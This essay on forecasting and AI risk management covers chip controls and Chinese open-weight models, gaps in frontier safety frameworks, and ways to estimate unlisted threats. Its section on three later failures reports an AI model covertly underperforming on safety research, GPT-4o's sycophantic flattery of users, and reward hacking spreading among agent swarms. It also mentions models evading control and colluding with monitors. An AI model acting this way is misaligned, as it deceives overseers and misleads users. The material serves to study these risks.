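All three leaders emerged while the United States was restricting chip sales to China. The restrictions didn't prevent new Chinese developers from reaching the top of the open ranking, but they may have made it harder. The AI Futures Project argues that DeepSeek succeeded partly because it bought many chips before the restrictions took effect, and that its true costs were probably nearer $1.6 billion than the $6 million in early reports.

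Anthropic also attributes much of China's progress to Chinese companies getting around the chip limits and training their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. The US government is now trying to stop both. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The accusation shows why "China" is too broad an option. The 2027 question names only four developers, so at least two of the six accused companies would fall under "another developer".

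A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

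Some developer has to lead the ranking, so the rule's effect on the estimate for "another developer" depends on whether the named or the unlisted developers lose more. Chips are a barrier to entry, which could lower the estimate by keeping out new developers. But all four named developers are Chinese, while the unlisted ones also include Google, OpenAI and Mistral, which the rule doesn't restrict.

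The earlier illustrative breakdown gave the four named developers 73% and the remainder 27%. Suppose 16 of those 27 points belong to other Chinese developers and 11 to developers elsewhere. If the rule cuts every Chinese developer's chances by a fifth relative to everyone else's, the remainder rises to 29% after rescaling. If the unlisted Chinese developers instead lose a third because they have fewer chips in reserve, while the named ones still lose a fifth, the remainder stays at 27%. If the unlisted ones lose half, it falls to 25%. These cuts are guesses, but their effects on the remainder largely cancel out in all three cases. The rule is therefore a good reason to move probability from Xiaomi to Google within the remainder, but it gives little reason to change the remainder's total.

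### From roles to names

Forecasters who start with names tend to list whoever has been in the news. The following procedure delays that step.

1. **Define the roles.** The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* does this by asking how many actors control advanced AI before deciding who they are. Other useful roles are close follower, chip supplier, publisher of open models, and user of someone else's model.
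2. **List the conditions for entry.** To lead the open-weight ranking, a developer needs enough chips, researchers who can train a large model, and a willingness to publish the weights. DeepSeek's example suggests that 1% of the world's computing power can be enough.
3. **Search for everyone who meets the conditions, or nearly does.** Xiaomi and Tencent already publish strong open models. Google and OpenAI have ample chips and researchers, so they could enter the contest simply by deciding to release a better open model.
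4. **Give entrants a line with a number.** The search will miss someone, and forecasters can compare the number with later results.
5. **Add a third actor to any policy argument.** If the advice no longer works, it depends on the short list.

The second step also shows how a named contestant could leave the contest. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* interprets Moonshot's release as a renewed commitment to openness, but adds that most Chinese labs' core strategy is closer to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If Moonshot kept its next model private, its place in the ranking would depend on an aging Kimi K3, and every other developer's chances would rise.

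### Adding a third actor to a race argument

Anthropic's paper is a good test for the last step because it describes two countries and two futures for 2028. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up AI adoption, which could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it doesn't act, and China catches up or overtakes it. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that a large lead would ease that pressure.

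Suppose the third actor is a developer outside China that publishes a model close to the frontier. Chinese companies could download it instead of distilling a closed one, so action against distillation would achieve less. Chip controls would still help, because companies need chips to run a model and improve it.

If the unlisted actor is a terrorist group that relies on open models, the advice is somewhat stronger, because the best open models now come mostly from China and slowing their developers would also delay the group. If the actor is a supplier country, the advice is more fragile, because the controls need cooperation from governments such as those of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

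A second American company complicates the forecast more. Suppose tighter controls would raise the chance of a 12-month lead over China from 20% to 60%. If that lead gave the top American developer enough time for safety work, the controls would add 40 percentage points to the chance of having that time. But suppose there is also a 70% chance, whatever happens in China, that another American company is within three months of the leader. The top developer would then have time for safety work in only 30% of the cases where the United States has a 12-month lead, and the controls would add just 12 points, raising the chance from 6% to 18%.

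A 70% chance is not extreme, since no model after GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. Anthropic could reply that a lead over China would make the US government more willing to impose safety rules on every American company. That would restore much of the benefit, but only if the government passed those rules. Chip controls can preserve a lead over China without such rules, but they can't stop American companies from racing each other.

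## Listing AI threats without treating the list as complete

Forecasters can cover the developers they forget by adding a single line for "another developer". AI companies need something similar for threats, because they build their tests and safeguards around the threats they have named. A list is closed if a company will act only on the threats listed, and open if the company also commits to look for others and deal with what it finds. Most of the documents that now govern frontier AI (the most capable models) use an open list when a company searches for threats but a closed one when it decides whether to release a model.

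### What the current documents require

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has the most closed list. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
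- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A disaster of any other kind falls outside the definition, however many people it kills. Companies can discuss such disasters in the safety frameworks the law requires them to publish, but they don't have to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A threat must meet five criteria to be added. OpenAI must be able to trace a path from the AI to the harm, and to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something older tools could not cause, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.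 OpenAI can still study threats that fail these criteria as "Research Categories", but these have no capability thresholds.

These rules are sensible for deciding what to test, but a threat that nobody can yet explain or measure fails the first two, and such threats make up a large part of what the list leaves out. In an earlier version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made a continuing search for "unknown unknowns" one of five main elements. The 2025 version has four main elements, none devoted to that search, although OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically.

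Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). The company promises to keep checking for other areas of severe risk. Yet it treats any model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as safe enough to release because such a model shouldn't be able to contribute much to severe harm, which follows only if the list is complete.

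Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that has to explain how it chose its threat models, cover "at a minimum" the listed ones, and assess the overall level of risk. The overall assessment would be a natural place to estimate the risk from unlisted threats, but the policy doesn't require such an estimate.

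The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most open. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories must also list other possible risks from much broader types. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives these types as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page says companies should consider current trends in AI research and adoption when they look for risks, and settle doubtful cases in good faith based on how probable and severe the harm is. But a risk that a company failed to identify still can't delay the release, because the company repeats the process until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks", as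 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains.

The table shows which threats have a category of their own in each document.

| Threat | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only without human oversight |
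| Manipulation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only chemical and biological weapons have a full entry in every column. OpenAI has also changed whether it lists manipulation. It tracked persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, lists harmful manipulation again, but the company is still working out how to assess it.

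A threat may fit none of the usual categories. Suppose a chatbot encourages thousands of users to stop taking medicine they need, and 60 of them die over several months. SB 53's definition doesn't cover this, because the deaths don't come from a single incident and the chatbot did none of the three listed things. The harm is too small for OpenAI's framework, and Google DeepMind's manipulation category concerns people who misuse a model, which nobody did here. A signatory of the EU Code would at least have to consider the case as a risk to public health. All three companies have other safety policies that might catch the problem, but their main frameworks give them no reason to test for it before release.

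### How incomplete lists have been

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) combines 43 published lists of AI risks into one taxonomy with 23 subdomains, such as privacy, weapons and loss of human control. The average list mentioned 34% of the subdomains, and the most comprehensive covered about 70%.

Many of the lists were narrow on purpose, so the 34% is not a failure rate. A paper about biased algorithms doesn't have to cover nerve gas. But the combined taxonomy contains only risks that someone had already written down, so the lists must cover a smaller share of all risks than of the taxonomy. The repository's maintainers later added a 24th subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI agents interact.

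People also tend to overestimate how complete their own lists are. In *Hypothesis Generation in an Automobile Malfunction Inference Task* (1982), Thomas Mehle asked expert mechanics and novices for possible causes of car trouble. Both groups produced few of the plausible causes and were too confident that they had found nearly all of them. This is much the same problem as in the fault-tree experiment, where people didn't notice that branches were missing from a list someone else had written.

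Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987), in *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance*, asked people for solutions to practical problems, such as a shortage of parking at their university. The typical person missed most of the good solutions the participants found between them, but believed they had missed little of importance. This suggests that several people working separately would do much better than one person trying harder.

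The participants spent minutes on these tasks, while AI companies have spent years on their frameworks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But there is good reason to doubt that experience alone solves the problem. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, points out that experts find mistakes by noticing cues. A missing branch in a diagram usually provides no cue, unlike a wrong connection. Experts who judge a fault tree complete are probably relying on their memory of similar trees and what those trees turned out to omit.

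Strigini argues that a person must see many similar problems and learn the correct answers to develop that kind of memory. Engineers who have worked on hundreds of pumps may have had this training, but nobody has had it for frontier AI, because there have been few generations of models and no one knows everything that can go wrong with any of them.

A list can also be incomplete because its authors deliberately left out a threat they knew about. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died. Software errors were among the main causes. The manufacturer's safety analysis had explicitly excluded leftover software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The tiny accident probabilities it gave therefore didn't include accidents caused by those errors.

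### Completeness as a separate uncertainty

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the events that could start one and following each through the plant's safety systems. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that nobody could prove such a list complete. The panel thought analysts should instead aim for reasonable assurance that whatever they had left out would add little to the risk.

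The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2017) separates three kinds of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Parameter uncertainty is about numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty is about how things work, such as what happens to a pump's seals when they overheat. Completeness uncertainty is about what the analysis leaves out. More data on pumps reduces parameter uncertainty, but it doesn't reduce the completeness uncertainty that comes from omitting earthquakes.

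The guidance then divides completeness uncertainty into known and unknown omissions. An analysis that covers equipment failures but not fires, for example, has a known omission. Analysts can often deal with a known omission by making a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its effect and checking whether that would change the decision. If it would, they have to analyze the omission properly. They can't do this for unknown omissions, so plants keep safety margins and several layers of protection that work whatever the cause of an accident.

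An AI company could easily use this format. Its report would state how uncertain the test results are, how uncertain it is that they predict real harm, and what the list omits. OpenAI's Research Categories already list known omissions. For each one, the company could estimate how bad the harm might plausibly be and whether that would change its decision to release a model. It would also need a separate numerical estimate for threats that nobody had named.

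### Three failures that came later

Three failures of AI models since 2025 show what threat lists miss. For each, it helps to ask whether earlier threat models included the failure and whether anyone had named its cause.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

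OpenAI had already named this failure in its published rules for model behavior, which told models not to be sycophantic, but it was missing from the list that controlled the release. Researchers had also identified much of the cause. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Two years earlier, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so training on their preferences can encourage flattery.

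OpenAI's framework, which the company had updated ten days before the release, sets out safeguards for two main routes to severe harm: a malicious user, and a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously. A chatbot that flatters a well-meaning user doesn't fit either description.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was covertly doing worse work on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. Existing threat models came close to naming this behavior. The Sandbagging Research Category in the 2025 framework covers models that perform differently in evaluations than in real conditions, but Astra also did worse on real work. Another category, Undermining Safeguards, includes sabotaging safeguards over time. Four months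 before OpenAI's report, Anthropic warned in its policy that models used inside AI companies could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence about their safety.

None of these documents named the likely cause. They mostly describe a model that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals, as the fictional AI in *AI 2027* does. Astra's ethical doubts don't fit that description, and a company that looked only for scheming could easily miss doubts like these.

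The third failure involves groups of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

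Researchers had written about AI systems cheating on their tasks for years, but the threat categories companies use when releasing models have no entry for cheating that spreads between agents, or for the cause of that spread. The closest is OpenAI's reference to a model colluding with the models that oversee it, but an agent can copy a teammate without colluding. Earlier research had described the cause in broad terms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists network effects among seven factors that make groups of agents risky.

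In all three cases, somebody had already described at least part of the problem. The easiest improvement for many companies may be to compare their release tests with existing research, including their own, before trying to imagine completely new problems. But three cases can't show that most failures are like this. People recognized these failures partly because they already had words for them, and a stranger failure might go unnoticed for much longer.

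### Drawing up a better list

Security teams usually start by asking what each attacker would want to do. That misses harms nobody intends, so a threat list needs at least two other starting points.

| Starting point | Question | A threat it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Who would want to misuse the model, and how? | A criminal group automates its cyberattacks |
| Harms | What could go badly wrong for people, even if nobody intends it? | A chatbot encourages users to stop taking their medicine |
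| Assets | What does the company depend on that the model could damage? | A model does poor safety research, and nobody notices |

Separate teams should work from these starting points without seeing one another's lists. If everyone meets in one room, the first few suggestions will influence all the others. The teams should also differ in background, because a nurse or a fraud investigator will probably add more than another machine learning engineer.

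Comparing the lists afterwards gives a rough estimate of what all of them missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team lists 24 threats and another lists 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24, or half. If it also found half of all the threats there are, its own 20 are half of the total, which must be 40. The general formula is

estimated total = (first list × second list) / number in common.

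The two teams found 32 different threats between them, and the formula estimates that they missed about eight more. That estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones. The estimate also depends on whether the teams count "phishing" and "online fraud" as one threat or two, so they should agree on the level of detail before they start.

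A company can test its reviewers more directly by removing known threats from a draft and counting how many they put back. The share they restore can go into Dellsén's formula for how much more confident the company should be in a list when reviewers find nothing missing. That share will probably be too high, because known threats are easier to restore than new ones are to discover.

The next step is open-ended testing, in which testers use the model for realistic work over days or weeks and report anything that worries them, whether or not it fits a category. These reports also need to influence the release decision, as the sycophantic GPT-4o shows. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem, but the company gave more weight to its favorable measurements. It later promised to block releases based on such impressions even when the measurements look good.

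Finally, the company should log every incident, including those that match none of the listed threats. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the EU Code, signatories recognize that they can't reconstruct the relevant information after a serious incident, because it may be scattered or overwritten by then, so they need to keep records in advance. OpenAI's incident plan already covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report.

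An incident log also provides a frequency for estimating the remainder, the probability left for threats not on the list. If six of the last 40 incidents fitted no category, the rule of succession gives a 17% chance that the next one won't either. Two people should classify each incident separately, using the list as it stood on the day of the incident. Otherwise they may force odd cases into existing categories or forget that a category was added only afterward. Small incidents may be a poor guide to large ones, so the 17% shouldn't be used directly in an estimate of catastrophic risk.

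### Asking many language models

A dozen language models can each produce a long list of threats in seconds, but they may all list the same ones, which would make them a poor substitute for the separate teams. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools. Each model answered most questions eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees and "hammer" 95% of those for tools, and in 28 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of the total.

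Parikh compared the models with American students in 14 of the categories, giving each model and each student one vote. The students' answers were as varied as an equal choice among 8.9 options, compared with 2.2 for the models. When the models avoided the favorite answer, they mostly agreed on the next one. For example, 91% of their answers for condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

Asking for originality helped only to a limited extent. When 44 of the models were asked to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different fruits, up from four when asked for any fruit, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Among 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning first, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned.

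The study used one-word answers to easy questions and did not test lists of threats. A model that answers "oak" when asked for one tree could still name fifty others, so long lists may overlap less. Still, agreement between models is weak evidence that a list is complete, and it can badly mislead anyone who uses the fish-counting formula. If two models each list 20 threats and share 18, the formula estimates a total of just over 22. Together they have listed 22, so the list looks almost complete, but the overlap might be large only because the models tend to give similar answers.

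A company can measure what each extra model contributes by counting the valid threats it lists that no earlier model or person had listed. If the fifth model adds none, the company should stop adding models and ask different people. Language models may be more useful for checking human lists, or for working from unusual starting points that people choose. Lightly trained models are also worth including because they gave some of the most varied answers in Parikh's study, although some were wrong.

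### Can anyone enforce an open category?

A company can test whether a model helps people make a known kind of weapon, but it can't test for "something else". Critics can therefore argue that an open category is useless if a vague worry isn't enough to stop a release, and dangerous if it is, because anyone could then stop every release by imagining a new threat. A government also shouldn't fine a company for failing to prevent something that nobody had thought of. These are good reasons for OpenAI's rule that a tracked threat must be measurable, and for the narrow definition in SB 53, which carries fines of up to $1 million per violation.

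This objection applies to testing for an unknown threat, but a regulator can instead check whether the company searched for one. It can ask which starting points the teams used, how many removed threats the reviewers restored, how many incidents fitted no category, and how long each of those incidents waited for a decision. The EU Code already works partly this way, since signatories must identify risks before they put a model on the market and report to the EU's AI Office on how they did it.

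Vague worries need a time limit so that they can't block releases forever. For example, a serious finding that fits no category could delay a release for two weeks while a named person investigates. By the end, that person would have to turn the worry into a specific threat with a test, or record why the release should go ahead. Some delays would turn out to be unnecessary, and two weeks might be too short for a new kind of problem. But the faults in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o became obvious after only a few days of use, so even a short delay could have prevented that release.

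A company could still comply only superficially, and it takes skilled officials to notice. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to monitor frontier AI development, and asked for a unit to do it. They also suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Companies can revise their own policies much faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

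Quick revision is also risky, because a company can remove a threat as easily as it can add one. Regulators could require companies to explain each removal publicly, as OpenAI did for persuasion, and to keep logging incidents involving the removed threat. If those incidents became more frequent or more serious, outsiders would have evidence that the threat should be put back on the list.

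## Deciding and updating when the remainder is unspecified

A company that treats its threat list as incomplete still has to decide how much to spend on unlisted threats. A numerical estimate of the risk from those threats lets it compare a safeguard against one named threat with a safeguard that limits damage from any cause. Without that estimate, the comparison leaves out the unlisted harms that the general safeguard would reduce, so that safeguard can easily look like a waste of money.

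### Splitting a safety budget

Suppose the imaginary AI developer has $10 million to spend on safeguards before it releases its next model. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the first serious harm within a year will be a cyberattack, and a 3% chance that it will be one of the other three named harms. The chance of an unlisted harm is r. Any of these harms would cause $1 billion of damage.

The company could spend everything on blocking cyberattacks, which would prevent 80% of the damage they cause. Or it could spend everything on a slow release, starting with a few customers, and on staff who can withdraw the model at any hour. This general safeguard would prevent 25% of the damage from any cause. Half the money spent on either option would give more than half its benefit, so an even split would prevent 60% of the damage from cyberattacks and then 16% of all the remaining damage.

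The cyber safeguard saves an expected 0.8 × 5% × $1 billion, or $40 million. The general one saves 0.25 × (8% + r) × $1 billion, which is also $40 million when r is 8%. If r is above 8%, the general safeguard saves more.

| Probability of an unlisted harm | All on cyberattacks | Even split | All on the general safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 million | $38 million | $20 million |
| 2% | $40 million | $41 million | $25 million |
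| 8% | $40 million | $51 million | $40 million |
| 25% | $40 million | $78 million | $83 million |

The even split is the best of the three options whenever r is between 1.25% and 20%, so the company doesn't have to settle whether r is 5% or 15%. This greatly weakens the objection that "something else" can't have a definite probability, because a company that can't defend an exact figure may still be able to defend "more than 1.25%".

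The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for choosing without probabilities. The decision-maker works out the most each option could fall short of the best available choice, then picks the option for which that figure is smallest. If r could be anything from 0% to 25%, the largest shortfall is about $43 million for the cyber safeguard, $20 million for the general one and under $5 million for the split. But if r could be as high as 50%, the split's largest shortfall rises to $27 million, and the rule favors the general safeguard. Using the rule still requires a judgment about which values of r are worth considering.

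The 25% figure is harder to defend than r because nobody can test a safeguard against a harm that nobody has described. If the general safeguard works only half as well against unlisted harms, r must be 16% instead of 8% for it to match the cyber safeguard.

### Planning around assumptions

Another approach starts with the company's plan and asks what could make it fail. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that the research organization RAND developed for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. It has five steps:

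1. List the assumptions that the plan depends on, including those nobody has written down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it during the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
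5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure anyway.

In a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedging action.

The method suits an unspecified remainder because many events can break the same assumption. The US Army's plans had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this assumption could have failed: an enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Army to leave, or the threat could have disappeared. The threat did disappear, although that had seemed unlikely. A plan for an army without European bases would have been useful in all three cases.

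To find such events, they asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Before describing the Army's new role, each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. These questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter, without requiring them to predict any. Forecasters could try the same exercise for the 2027 contest. Someone who wakes up on 31 December 2027 might ask whether Moonshot still publishes its weights, or whether an American company has released its best model.

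For the AI developer's release plan, part of the result might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can withdraw the model within a day | A rehearsal takes longer than a day | Require customers to keep a backup model | Prepare a restricted version that can replace it in an hour |
| The company's logs reveal serious harm | Outsiders report two harms that the logs missed | Log more kinds of complaint | Pay hospitals and schools to report problems |
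| Behavior in tests resembles behavior in use | Users report behavior that no test produced | Test on real customers' tasks | Limit what the model can do without approval |

None of the signposts is tied to a particular threat, but they still have to be clear enough that people can't argue them away, which is difficult. Dewar and colleagues considered how planners would know that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and concluded that even several UN interventions wouldn't settle it. They recommend using more than one signpost for most assumptions and deciding in advance who will watch them.

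The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal and comes from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical exercise uncovers one or two important assumptions that the planners hadn't noticed. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans depended on the economic boom continuing, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar also accepts that no planner can find every way a plan might fail.

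### Testing a plan in many futures

Robust decision making, also developed at RAND, does something similar by computer on a much larger scale. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. First, the people involved agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then simulate a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. Next, they look for what the failures have in common. Finally, everyone compares changes to the plan that would prevent those failures, and the cycle repeats if necessary.

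In 2005, a Southern California water agency wrote a 25-year plan that didn't consider climate change. RAND simulated the plan in 200 possible futures, counting it as a failure if costs were at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. The failures came mainly from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, less water soaking into the ground, and a larger climate effect on imported water than expected.

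RAND then tried an adaptive version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a preset limit. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency also chose to add more recycling and water storage, which cut the number to 25.

These counts aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each future is. The analysts also varied only six uncertain quantities across the 200 futures, so a plan can pass every test and still fail for a reason nobody included. The adaptive plan has some protection against this. If an earthquake cut off a major supply, the gap between supply and demand would grow and trigger a response, even though no simulation included earthquakes. An AI company could get similar protection by responding to a rise in reported harms of any kind, whether or not it can explain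 them.

The method can also expose an outcome that analysts have ruled out without discussion. In 2007 the US Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied this compensation from 0% to 100% of losses and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. This showed that the agencies' conclusion depended on one extreme assumption, without requiring a prediction of what Congress would do.

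### The case for resilience

Some researchers want governments to apply the same reasoning to AI as a whole. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favor a broad set of defenses, of which aligning AI models is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defenses and argue that it must become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a related argument earlier, observing that many approaches focus on how companies develop and release AI capabilities and proposing to build up society's ability to adapt as well.

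In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give the fuller case for resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restricting access to dangerous models depends on a single chokepoint, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Better software patching and rewards for people who report security flaws help against an attack wherever it comes from.

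Kapoor and Narayanan are answering the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks are unusual because even its developers can't foresee them, and that this justifies extraordinary government restrictions. Both sides use unforeseen dangers to support their policies. Thompson's argument is stronger if the dangers are too severe to recover from, and theirs is stronger if restrictions would fail anyway.

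General measures can be too weak against a specific, severe threat. Suppose the AI developer's main worry is an engineered pathogen instead of a cyberattack, with a 0.5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A safeguard that prevents 80% of that damage saves an expected $400 million. If each unlisted harm would still cause only $1 billion of damage, the general safeguard would save as much only if r were 107%, which is impossible. But if an unlisted harm could also cause $100 billion of damage, an r of just over 1% would be enough.

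Even that comparison overstates the value of the general safeguard, because withdrawing an AI model doesn't remove a virus that someone has already made with its help. Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals for biology are more targeted and include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker used AI, but they address only one kind of harm. They would do nothing, for example, for people whom a chatbot had persuaded to stop taking their medicine.

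Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition won't be smooth by default and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at risk. They also admit that resilience requires coordination among many organizations, which the US government has not been good at. A company choosing safeguards today should rely less on public defenses that don't exist yet.

### When someone finds a missing item

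Suppose a forecaster gives A 50%, B 30% and the remainder 20%, and then learns of a new possibility, C. Bayes' theorem doesn't say what to do, because C had no probability of its own to update. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old items should keep their relative probabilities. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

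The rule has this name because it adds a possibility, whereas ordinary updating eliminates them. It requires A and B to stay in the ratio 5 to 3, but it doesn't determine how much probability C should get or where that probability should come from. All three revisions below satisfy it.

| | A | B | C | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 50% | 30% | – | 20% |
| Remainder shrinks | 50% | 30% | 8% | 12% |
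| Remainder stays the same | 45% | 27% | 8% | 20% |
| Remainder grows | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

When a newly identified outcome, C, is given a probability of 8%, the simplest revision takes all of it from the remainder, since C was already part of it. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) allows the remainder to shrink, stay the same or grow after a discovery. When explorers found a new region of the Earth, fewer regions were left to find. The discovery of DNA's structure, by contrast, answered some questions but showed biologists how much more they didn't know.

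Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that becoming aware of a new possibility can also reasonably change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you, which you had never considered. This makes an affair less likely relative to their being just good friends.

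A defender of the rule could say that you first became aware of the party, which left the ratio alone, and then learned something that changed it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, and they seem to be right about the party example, because the friend offered an idea but no new facts. The defense works better for many forecasts. Suppose A is DeepSeek, B is Alibaba, and C is a new company founded by former DeepSeek researchers. DeepSeek has lost staff, so a forecaster might move to 44% for DeepSeek, 36% for Alibaba, 8% for the new company and 12% for the remainder. The departures are ordinary evidence against DeepSeek, which the forecaster can treat separately from the new company's existence.

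Keeping the old ratios is a good starting point, as long as the forecaster then asks whether the discovery favors one old item over another. Sometimes the discovery may eliminate an old item altogether, which Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow for in a more general version of the rule.

People seem to follow the rule without being taught it. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022), participants estimated the contents of an urn before and after an unexpected change, and their estimates showed no systematic departure from the old ratios. They were much worse at expecting further surprises. On average, they gave no probability to prizes they hadn't seen, though this was reasonable at first for those who had been told that the original urn held exactly two prizes. The surprise changed this only for some of the participants who had been warned that new prizes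 were possible. The later version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds that people eventually abandon their old view entirely when the whole system might have changed.

### Why the remainder may need to grow

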